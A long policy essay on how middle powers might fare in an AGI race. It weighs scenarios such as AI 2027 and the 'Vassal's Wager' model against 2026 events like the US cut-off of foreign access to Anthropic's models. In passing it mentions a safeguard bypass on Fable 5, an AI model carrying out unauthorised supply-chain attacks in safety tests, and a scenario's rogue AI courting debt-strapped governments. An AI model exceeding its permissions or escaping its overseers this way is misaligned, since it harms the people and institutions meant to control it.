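War is more likely when AI progress is easy to predict or the leader can't hide its work, because the other side knows it is running out of time. Secrecy lowers the risk of war but makes it easier for one country to win outright, and middle powers have reason to fear both outcomes. If AI progress levels off, manipulative AI could also damage the public debate that democracies rely on.

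Amadori and colleagues don't think middle powers could win the race or stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but probably only for the few years the superpowers would need to build their own supply chains. Nuclear threats would be unreliable because they would be too vague and carrying them out would be too dangerous. That leaves siding with one superpower and hoping it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager".

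Backing a superpower works out for an ally only if the superpower wins the race, avoids a great war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the ally's sovereignty. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. The ally might be able to influence the early steps by supplying chips or soldiers, but it would have almost no influence over the last one, because by then it could not resist or punish the superpower.

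Even odds this bad don't show that allying with a leading state is a mistake, because war and runaway AI would threaten neutral countries too. The fair comparison is between an ally and a neutral country if both dangers are avoided. Suppose that a victorious America would have a 70 per cent chance of respecting its allies' sovereignty, a victorious China would have a 20 per cent chance of respecting the sovereignty of America's allies, and either would have a 50 per cent chance of respecting a neutral country's. If America has a 70 per cent chance of winning, its ally has a 55 per cent chance of keeping its sovereignty, compared with 50 per cent for a neutral country. If the race is even, the ally's chance falls to 45 per cent, and neutrality is the better choice. These numbers are guesses, but a government that chooses to ally should have some reason to believe that the winner will treat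 its friends better than bystanders.

Chatham House gives a more encouraging picture of alignment with America. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American datacentre programme, after using its money, energy and location to negotiate for advanced AI models and investment. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That seems fair today, but the country got these terms while America wanted its money and electricity. The model describes a later period in which America might not need either from other countries.

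Some countries may also be able to avoid choosing between America and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes technological "swing states" that act as intermediaries between the two. The superpowers trade with each other even as they compete, which leaves more room for intermediaries than a complete split would. The paper concedes that staying non-aligned has become harder, because countries are now so deeply involved in global networks of trade, technology and finance. An intermediary needs two sides, so swing states would lose that role if one superpower won the race.

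The assumption of a race is also open to question. Rendall and colleagues agree that a country with superintelligence might end the system of independent states and replace it with a hierarchy that it leads. But they write that China doesn't yet seem determined to race for superintelligence, and they want America to avoid provoking it. If they are right, states can still avoid the bleak choices in the model. Amadori and colleagues could accept this, since their forecast only applies if governments fail to cooperate.

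I also question how quickly better AI research becomes military power. A superintelligence could design an excellent missile defence in a week, but someone would still have to build it. A longer build would give Dutch or Korean suppliers more time to bargain and a frightened rival more time to attack.

### Left out of a success

Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that 193 countries without a leading AI company could suffer even without a war, and even if AI is safe and does what its makers want. The better things go for America, the more trouble he expects elsewhere. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American companies collect most of the profits, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively.

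People in San Francisco worry that AI will create a "permanent underclass" of citizens who can never catch up. Leicht thinks Americans have protections against this that foreigners lack. They elect a government that could tax the AI companies, restrict automation or take over the laboratories. The companies' profits also add to American tax revenue, which can support people who lose their jobs. If an accountant in São Paulo loses her job to an American AI, her government has to support her but may collect very little tax from the company that replaced her.

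Foreign customers may also be the last to get the technology. AI companies and American officials have reason to favour customers at home because they fear that rivals will copy the models, that criminals will misuse them, and that there won't be enough computing power for everyone. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included no foreign companies or governments. A later executive order gave the American government up to 30 days' exclusive use of new frontier models before their public release.

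Even a month's delay could matter in cyberwarfare and financial trading, where AIs compete directly. Leicht also points out that AI can harm a country that doesn't use it. Foreign criminals can use AI to attack the country's banks, and foreign manufacturers can use it to undercut the country's exports.

Leicht thinks a rich country is most likely to end up on the periphery by trying to build its own alternative to American AI. The government first requires its ministries to buy domestic AI. Because the domestic product is worse, the government puts up barriers against American competitors to protect it. Local companies then have to use inferior AI, which makes their own products less competitive, so they ask for protection too. Each round of protection makes it more painful to open the economy again.

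South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries and then successfully rejoined world markets, but Leicht argues that they grew faster than the outside world while protected. Today's middle powers have ageing populations and would grow more slowly than the countries whose competition they were shutting out. At the growth rates in the top row of the earlier table, five years of isolation would multiply the ratio of the leader's economy to theirs by 3.2.

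People on the periphery could still live well by today's standards. They would eventually get new medicines and cheaper goods, and might avoid some of the unemployment and unrest that AI caused elsewhere. Leicht compares them to an 18th-century society that took no part in the Industrial Revolution and was content with slightly better sailing ships until steel-hulled steamships arrived, by which time it was too late to compete.

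His claim about regulation is too strong. Schwab and colleagues point out that a country without a frontier company can still control how others use models on its territory and require developers to prove certain things before selling there. This works best for countries whose markets the companies need, so India might be able to enforce rules that Ghana could not, although even India can't force a company to sell there.

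A government without an AI laboratory of its own could still tax sales, land, electricity and local profits. Germany could tax the robot factory in Davidson's example even if an American AI ran it. Tax revenue would depend partly on competition among AI suppliers. If several companies sell similar models, prices should fall and more of the gain should go to their customers, but a single supplier could charge customers nearly as much as the model was worth to them. Davidson's critic in the comments doubts that competition would help for long, because he expects superintelligent systems to be smart enough to coordinate on prices unless strict rules stop them.

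It is also unclear how many jobs AI will destroy. Leicht admits that economists disagree about this, and that past technologies changed work without abolishing it. If AI mostly changes jobs in Brazil rather than destroying them, its government will need far less foreign tax revenue to support the unemployed. Leicht thinks Americans would still adjust more easily, since they live in one large economy with few barriers to trade or movement.

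### How one loss leads to another

Leicht advises staying close to the American frontier. Much of his advice matches the recommendations in *Europe 2031*, including hosting American datacentres in return for guaranteed access, making it easier for workers to change jobs, and specialising in things that AI makes more valuable. He acknowledges that the drawbacks include "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and a degree of political submission, but he would accept economic dependence to avoid falling hopelessly behind. In an earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, he warned that countries which don't understand how fast AI is moving might instead drift into dependence on America's adversaries.

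Hosting datacentres may be a poor way to gain influence. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries in regions such as Latin America could get stuck in this low-value role. Brookings worries more than Leicht about dependence, because it would expose not only a country's economy but also its culture, politics and defence to decisions made abroad. Even so, it advises against isolation and accepts that middle powers can't match the superpowers in everything.

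An economic gap can also become a military one. A leader with 99 per cent of world output could spend 1 per cent of it on weapons and match everything the rest of the world produced. Winter-Levy objected to Davidson that nuclear weapons break this link between wealth and force. America's economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but America can't tell North Korea what to do. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, though he suspects that a large enough lead in technology would eventually defeat nuclear weapons.

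A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Davidson thinks other countries would catch up once the leader eventually ran out of new technology to discover. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it is available only in space. If a country with 90 per cent of world output had already used its lead to claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, little would be left for the others to claim.

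The Forethought post on middle powers proposes that these states first use what America needs from them to stay as strong as possible. If that failed, they would demand that any superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gave the order. America could still outgrow them, and they might have little say in world affairs, but they would be safe from conquest and their citizens might be extremely rich. The post argues that America would give up little by agreeing, since it doesn't want to conquer Britain or Japan.

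The promise would be worthless if America could still retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. To make it credible, America would have to give up those abilities, which would mean permanently handing much of its military and political power to a machine. The post concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also struggle to check the promise, because they would have to work out whether the AI or its owners would win a fight for control.

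Non-leading states may find it easier to keep some influence than to stay equal to the leaders. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that small groups of middle powers can gain influence by combining different strengths, without any of them becoming independent in AI. One might bring engineers, another cheap electricity and a third a large market. Many middle powers also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

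CFR doubts that this will be enough if the best models keep getting more expensive and start to improve themselves. I think that depends on what a coalition wants. Ten countries that buy AI together could probably get a better price and some protection against being cut off. But to persuade America to slow down, they would have to offer or withhold something it values more than winning.

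## Which assumptions decide the outcome, and what do events so far say about them?

Five assumptions most affect how other countries fare in these texts: that the leader stays ahead, that America will stop needing its allies, that AI defeats nuclear deterrence, that the leader's aims are known and kind, and that allies keep access to its models. The second matters because a group of countries can bargain with America only while America needs something from it. By mid-October 2026, the lead was still only about half a year and America still depended on foreign factories. Allies had also learned that a letter from Washington could cut off their access to the best AI within hours.

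### Does the lead last?

Aschenbrenner's essay, Amadori and colleagues' model and Carnegie's Chokepoint World all depend on the leader's systems staying far ahead of anything other countries can get elsewhere. So far the lead looks short and fairly steady. In July 2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* put open models such as DeepSeek's roughly half a year behind the best ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are six and a half months behind. Both figures are too rough to show a change of a few weeks, but neither suggests that the lead has vanished or grown to several years.

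Anthropic expects a longer delay for the skill that worries governments most, finding and exploiting flaws in software. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as its Mythos model within six to twelve months. Anthropic first let outsiders use Mythos in April, so the predicted lag is about eight to fourteen months. The first rival could match Mythos sooner, since the prediction is about many companies.

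A dispute that month provided a small test. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same task to weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same flaws. For this task, a bank in Jakarta would have lost nothing by using the Chinese model. But Anthropic was defending its product against the charge that it was dangerous, and it describes the task as routine. It also claims that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

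These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In *AI 2027*, the lead that matters is the one OpenBrain's internal model has over everyone else's. If an American company uses a model for two months before releasing it, a Chinese rival that seems six and a half months behind could be eight and a half months behind. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap might be smaller.

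Leicht gives reasons the gap could narrow or widen. Open models were catching up in 2025, but most new progress came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. American developers led in agents, and China's shortage of chips may hurt it most there. He adds that if criminals did enough damage with open models, even China might have to stop releasing its best ones. Kenya and Brazil would then fall further behind even if no one had built a better model.

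A lead that stays at six months can still become decisive, because six months covers far more progress once research speeds up. Governments that want to know how far behind they are should therefore also watch how quickly the best models improve.

### Does the leader stop needing its allies?

RAND's New '90s scenario assumes that America comes to depend far less on foreign suppliers, and Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace those suppliers within a few years. The time it took to build the present supply chain gives some idea of whether that is realistic.

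| What America needs | Main suppliers | How long it took, or would take |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | About 20 years from early development to mass production |
| Factories for those chips | TSMC in Taiwan | About four and a half years for TSMC's first Arizona plant, from announcement to volume production |
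| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Several years for a new factory; one supplier is already American |
| Bases and radar sites | Japan, Britain, Australia, Denmark (in Greenland) and others | Depends on finding another host in the right place |

The Dutch machines look hardest to replace. Anyone copying them would need less than twenty years, because they would know that the method works and could hire people who had already used it. But even ten years is longer than the whole story in *AI 2027*. Dutch power is still limited, because the machines' light sources come from a plant in San Diego and Washington could therefore stop ASML's production. In *Europe 2031*, the Dutch give in when Washington threatens to use rules on American technology.

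Taiwan's position is weaker than the table suggests, because each new plant in Arizona makes the loss of Taiwan less disastrous for America and so reduces what Taiwan can ask for in return for its chips. America still depends on TSMC and ASML for the production it has moved, however, since TSMC built the Arizona plant with its own engineers and ASML's machines.

A new chip designer doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Leicht noted in 2025 that the chips Huawei and Amazon were adding that year came to nearly a tenth of all the AI chips added in 2024. Amazon's chips make it less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC manufactures both companies' chips. Of the two, only Huawei was trying to stop relying on the allied supply chain, and it was doing so for China.

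Memory chips give South Korea its best leverage over the United States, but less than it seems, because Micron, which also makes them, is American. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States would still need other allies if it fell out with South Korea. A coordinated threat by South Korea, Taiwan and Japan would be much more serious than a threat by one of them, but harder to arrange, since each would be tempted to take the others' customers.

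Withholding chips works faster than withholding the machines that make them. If America's stock of AI chips were doubling every year, losing all new chips would leave it with about 71 per cent of what it would otherwise have had after six months, and half after a year. Such a loss would hurt a company in a close race, but it might not stop one that was a few months from automating its research.

Bases are different because their value depends on where they are, so America can't replace them with sites at home. It would need bases in Japan, such as those on Okinawa, in a war over Taiwan, and radar in Yorkshire and Greenland helps it detect missiles. Satellites could take over some of this work. A victory won by cyberattack or economic growth would require few of these sites, so bases give allies the most influence in scenarios where conventional war still matters.

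The events of June 2026 suggest that controlling a chokepoint in the chip supply chain doesn't guarantee a country good treatment. When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese users lost access too. Chokepoints are better suited to slow negotiations. The four governments could hardly have stopped chip shipments over an outage that lasted less than three weeks, because doing so would have hurt their own companies far more than the outage did.

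### Does AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as a possibility. If Aschenbrenner is right, nuclear-armed states could lose the protection that now lets even a poor country resist a rich one.

Nuclear deterrence requires only that enough of a country's weapons survive an attack to do unbearable damage in return, even if the country couldn't win the war. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an attacker would have to meet many demanding technical conditions before it could safely ignore the threat of retaliation. They cite several sceptics, including Coates, who concludes that having powerful AI alone probably wouldn't give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

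The sceptics' case is stronger when the arsenal is large. Suppose a defence has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. Against 1,000 warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. A single warhead might destroy a city, and the attacker couldn't test its defences against a real nuclear strike beforehand. Its rival could meanwhile add decoys, build more missiles or hide its launchers better.

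But a small arsenal is much easier to defeat. Against 40 warheads, the same defence would let one or more through only 4 per cent of the time. The failures also might not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine might find them all, and a software flaw could disable every missile at once. Aschenbrenner can also reply that sceptics are judging superintelligence by what human engineers know how to do.

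This matters a great deal for Britain because it normally keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol. An enemy that could track that submarine might remove most of the deterrent in one attack. Britain also draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States and relies on American facilities to maintain them. This arrangement has worked for decades, but it would be a poor basis for resisting the United States itself.

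France is better placed than Britain because it makes its own missiles and has nuclear-armed aircraft as well as submarines, but it keeps few submarines at sea at any time. An AI that couldn't disarm Russia could still disable the British and French deterrents, so the sceptics' case applies less strongly to Britain and France than to Russia.

India has a different problem, since one of its main nuclear rivals is China, a leading state. India relies heavily on land-based missiles and aircraft, and has only a few missile submarines. If China could use AI to track India's mobile launchers, India would be less safe from China, with which it has a border dispute. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend India with nuclear weapons. An American lead over China might protect India for a while, but only if the United States chose to help.

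Deterrence can also fail even if the weapons would have survived. Patell and Guest argue that a rival might attack America's AI programme because it believes America will gain a decisive advantage, whether or not such an advantage is possible. An American radar site in Britain or a datacentre in the Emirates could then be a target in the war.

Nuclear weapons don't help against smaller kinds of coercion. Nuclear-armed Britain and France lost access to Anthropic's models in June, as Denmark did, because no reasonable government would threaten nuclear war over a software licence. Even if the sceptics are right about deterrence, it protects a country from conquest but does little to protect its access to AI, its income or its influence.

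### Are the leader's aims known and benign?

An ally that makes Amadori and colleagues' "Vassal's Wager" depends on the winner to respect its sovereignty, and members of Aschenbrenner's outer group depend on the winner to keep its promises. An ally could prepare more easily if it at least knew what the leader was trying to win.

Leicht describes three ideas of victory that compete within both superpowers:

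- Military victory. AI is a weapon, so the leader guards it closely, even from friendly countries that might leak it or let spies steal it. A middle power needs to choose a patron, make itself indispensable and prove that it can protect secrets.
- Economic victory. AI is more like oil, and the leader wants to sell as much as it can. A middle power needs something to sell in return, such as data, minerals or manufactured goods, so that it can afford the models and chips. Leicht thinks this might be the most stable world and the fairest.
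- A hybrid of the two. The leader sells AI on conditions that bind buyers to its side and shut out its rival. A middle power gets access by offering its resources or factories in an exclusive deal.

The two superpowers may also choose different aims. America might restrict access to its models to protect its lead while China, unable to close the gap, gives its models away or sells them cheaply. A country like Italy could save money by choosing Chinese models, then find that the restricted American systems had become essential to its security or industry. Leicht thinks this would be the hardest world for middle powers. Poorer countries have fewer options in any of the three worlds, and he warns that their growing number of skilled digital jobs may not help, because AI is likely to disrupt that kind of work most.

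American policy since then has fit all three. Leicht observed that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about market share, but he warned against mistaking it for a settled strategy. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 treated AI as a military secret. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that Kazakhstan joined the same month, looks like the hybrid, because the State Department expects its trusted partners to avoid rival groups.

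The administration also changed its methods quickly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that an early June executive order made government testing of new models voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models. By then, the Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use. A foreign ministry that read the executive order carefully would have wrongly predicted what Washington did next.

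#### How a leader could promise restraint

Even if other states know a leader's aims, those aims may not be benign. Patell and Guest consider how America could convince other states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They define restraint as a decision not to trample other states even if America could easily do so.

One weakness of ordinary promises here is that the balance of power changes after they are made. If America agreed to forfeit $1 trillion for breaking its word, the penalty would be about 3 per cent of its current yearly output. If AI then made its economy 30 times larger, the same penalty would be only about 0.1 per cent. A country planning to break its promise could keep it until it was powerful enough, then break it and pay the penalty.

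The promise is also weak because the people who make it may change. A new president may want different things, and the present one may become more aggressive once total dominance seems possible. Foreign governments can't learn much about this from past behaviour, because no American official has ever held that much power.

Patell and Guest examine several ways to deter America from breaking a promise. A president could make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage America's reputation. But American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if they thought America had gained from it. Other countries could punish America only if they still had some power over it after the promise was broken.

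A stronger method is to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". Their measures for a restraint strategy include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing how America authorises war. Forethought's proposal for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries is similar, and outsiders would need to check it too.

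They accept that if everyone knew America was about to gain overwhelming power alone, any promise of restraint would be hard to believe. Reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure. Suppose China saw a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then trample China. The overall risk would be 10 per cent. If American restraint halved the last figure, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish.

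The paper is written for Washington and deals mainly with adversaries. America's reason to reassure China is to avoid an attack, which nobody expects from Denmark. Denmark would still benefit from rules that forbade an American AI to violate any country's sovereignty. But restraint in this sense covers only a country's survival. America could keep its promise and still cut off Danish hospitals from its models or demand a controlling vote in ASML.

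### Do allies keep access?

Amodei's coalition and the favoured group in *Europe 2031* both depend on the leading state treating trusted allies better than other foreigners. In 2026 Washington had a chance to do this with Anthropic's Mythos.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. In April it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. On 2 June it added about 150 more, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Anthropic chose individual organisations, so a company's access didn't give its government a right to the model.

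On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It couldn't check nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone.

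The government acted because of the Amazon report on Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to make Anthropic pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until US national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which might take a few weeks. The German broadcaster DW reported concerns about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. This was a reason to keep the models from adversaries, but the government made no exception for allies.

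Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow, that other public models could do the same work, and that the government should block models only through a clear legal process. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also calls export controls a blunt tool. Governments designed them for goods and technical information that cross borders. An AI model's weights can stay in America while people abroad use the model over the internet, so it isn't clear what counts as an export.

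The cut-off was almost complete, but some early Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, then told it on the day of the order that it would no longer get access.

#### Who got the models back first

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie notes that the permission covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model before the French government could. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide after 19 days without public access.

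Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. ENISA had it by 10 September, about three months after its release. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Something similar happens to the Five Eyes in *AI 2027*, where they get limited access to Agent-3 a month before Agent-4 arrives.

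Allied pressure seems to have had little to do with the lifting of the order. Foreign users got Fable 5 back through a deal between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic says it worked with American officials for two weeks and in that time trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

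Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that besides the order, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this process should become the normal way to release models.

#### The British testers

Britain is the best evidence that a close ally can keep special access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was among the first organisations outside America to test Mythos, and it helped check Fable 5's safeguards before release. AISI can warn a developer about a danger but can't stop a release, and its access doesn't let British companies use the model.

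In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute later said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a White House request, although Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

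AISI was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such findings also help Americans, which is Britain's main argument for keeping its access.

The argument didn't prevent a wider restriction. In late September, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

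Washington reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain regained access by persuasion, without controlling a chokepoint, but Washington could withdraw it again.

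#### How much a few events can prove

These events show that the US government has a legal tool that can cut off every foreign user, and that it is willing to use it without exempting allies. They also show that an American company will obey the same evening, even when it disagrees.

They are much weaker evidence about what America would do with AGI. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that America is generous, meaning that it would keep its allies supplied. The government estimates that a generous America would have had a 30 per cent chance of ordering a cut-off like the one in June, and an ungenerous America a 60 per cent chance. After the order, it should lower its estimate of generosity to 33 per cent. If a generous America would then have had a 90 per cent chance of lifting the order within three weeks, and an ungenerous one a 60 per cent chance, the estimate should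 rise to 43 per cent after the reversal. The numbers are invented, but the net change in this example is only seven percentage points, which is why an order followed by a quick reversal shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

The circumstances would also be different with AGI. In 2026 Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back, and America still needed its allies' chips and goodwill. A company that used AGI mainly for its own research would lose less money by shutting foreigners out, and Washington might consider such a system far more dangerous to share. But the June order was a hurried response to a new problem, and a government with more practice might find a way to restrict adversaries without punishing allies.

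### The coalition and the US-China dialogue

The coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed in 2024 did not exist by mid-October 2026. In May, Dubach found no sign of Aschenbrenner's version, and in June Amodei was still arguing for his own. Pax Silica covers the supply-chain part of the plan, but its members include Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy, and they don't build AI together or vote on how America uses it. Project Glasswing shares a powerful model with organisations in friendly countries, but a private company runs it, and the US government showed in June that it could overrule that company.

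Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to be an "honest broker" that helps write one set of global standards for frontier AI. LBC reports that this will be the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. The plan is hard to reconcile with Britain's expectation that it will belong to an American-led bloc. It may also bring Britain into conflict with Donald Trump, who has said he will resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

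On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is bilateral, so Britain, Japan and the European Union have no seat, though Washington may consult them privately. The same day, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that British testers stood to lose access to new American models.

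## What do the scenarios leave out?

AGI scenarios mostly leave out joint action by middle powers, allied elections, existing treaties, datacentres built abroad, states that could disrupt the leader, and the jobs and debts of poorer countries. Allies in the scenarios also rarely lobby for access, as a British minister did in October 2026 when he persuaded Washington to let his country's testers use new American models. Some of these factors would make little difference in a fast race. But a treaty, a foreign datacentre or an act of sabotage could change what America does within weeks, and the games that might have shown this seldom have anyone playing an ally.

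### Alliances, elections and treaties

In *AI 2027*, middle powers act together only by holding summits, which fail. Anirudh Suri, who runs an Indian investment fund, describes more serious cooperation in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*. India would contribute engineers, France low-carbon computing and Japan precision hardware. They would share a "Common Compute Reserve", a network of computing centres for their researchers and start-ups. They would also set conditions on access to their markets. An American company that wanted Indian customers might have to build datacentres in India, train local engineers and hand over model weights. If Washington cut the three countries off, they would switch to open models and European chip designs.

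Suri's precedent is Airbus, which European countries created because none of them could compete with American aircraft makers alone. But Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, and *AI 2027* covers only about five years, so a shared laboratory would probably come too late in such a race. A joint threat might come in time if the group could agree on it by early 2027. OpenBrain would then have had a commercial reason to let British testers see its internal models, and allies might have learned about Agent-3 months before the October leak. Suri concedes that members would be tempted to make separate deals, as countries did over tariffs.

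*AI 2027* mostly depicts American public opinion. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but no foreign election affects the story. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, two months after Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in the scenario. A candidate might promise to ban American AI from public services or to host it for money, and the winner would arrive at the October summits with a mandate for their chosen policy.

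Elections can also weaken allies, because a caretaker government would hesitate to start a trade war with America. The Dutch took 299 days to form a government after their 2021 election, about as long as *AI 2027* takes to get from Agent-2 in January to the committee's vote in October.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose new coalitions, but America already has treaties that would apply sooner. Under a 1960 exchange of notes, it must consult Japan before using its bases there for combat, except to defend Japan itself. President Eisenhower added that America did not intend to act against Japan's wishes. If America wanted to fight from Okinawa during the Taiwan standoff that AI 2027 sets in February 2027, the Japanese prime minister would surely ask why. Japan might therefore learn of Agent-2's importance eight months before the leak, when allies still had time to make demands.

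Any NATO member can also call a meeting when it believes its security is under threat. Denmark could do so the day after the October leak. The other members couldn't force America to pause, but the American ambassador would have to face questions from 31 allies about a rogue AI. NATO's promise of mutual defence depends on where an attack happens. An attack on an American datacentre in Norway could bring in the whole alliance, whereas the Iranian strike on the Emirates in the AI Futures Project's second story would not.

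### Datacentres abroad and the states that could attack them

In *AI 2027*, AI datacentres use 38 gigawatts of power worldwide in 2026, with 33 in the United States and 5 in China, Europe, the Gulf and everywhere else. A month after the scenario appeared, the United States and the Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to reach 5 gigawatts alone. OpenBrain needs about 6 gigawatts in 2026, so one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about a sixth of its supply.

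A Gulf state that hosted American companies' servers could change either ending. In the slowdown ending, the President can order American companies to give up their computing power, but an Emirati ruler would control the land and electricity, and might ask for the full version of Safer-4 before he cooperated. In the race ending, the Emirati intelligence service might copy OpenBrain's weights from servers in the country. Unlike Russia, the Emirates would then have both the model and enough chips there to run it.

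Latin America could become a host too. Mexico has more than $82 billion of cloud facilities in operation or planned, according to an Infobae analysis that draws on a September 2026 debate with Mexican academics, though there may not be enough electricity for all of them. Investors have pledged over $80 billion for Brazilian datacentres, about half of it from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In *AI 2027*, China sends more than 80 per cent of its new chips to one guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. A Chinese company with a large share of its chips in Brazil would be harder for Beijing to nationalise, and Washington would press Brazil to shut down the company's datacentres there. Brazil's president would then face a decision that mattered to both superpowers.

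The scenarios give foreign attackers even less attention than foreign hosts. Russia never carries out its threats in *AI 2027*, yet it wouldn't need good AI to damage a datacentre's power supply, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain in October 2027, so a three-month blackout at OpenBrain's main sites could put China ahead. The blackout could also start a war between the United States and China if Washington blamed Beijing for a Russian attack.

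### The view from countries that scenarios barely mention

In *AI 2027*, AI starts to take jobs in late 2026, beginning with those of junior software engineers. Programmers in Bengaluru and call-centre staff in Manila do similar work for foreign clients. The Philippines earns more than $30 billion a year from outsourced office work, which employs over a million people. Some poorer countries also need the foreign currency from such work to pay their debts.

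Suppose a country earns $30 billion a year in foreign currency, including $10 billion from office work. It spends $22 billion on imported food, fuel and medicine and $6 billion on foreign debt, so it has $2 billion left over. If AI halves the income from office work, the country is $3 billion short. It must then default, borrow more or import less. These numbers are invented, but *Europe 2031* describes a similar squeeze in France and Italy, which have far richer taxpayers and the support of a central bank.

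In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, poverty ends in 2029, two or three years after jobs started to disappear. A president who couldn't pay for fuel during those years would find it very hard to refuse the offer that the rogue Agent-4 makes in the AI Futures Project's second story, so debt could affect which governments host a hostile AI. Debt relief would then be a cheap security measure for America, but these stories don't include it.

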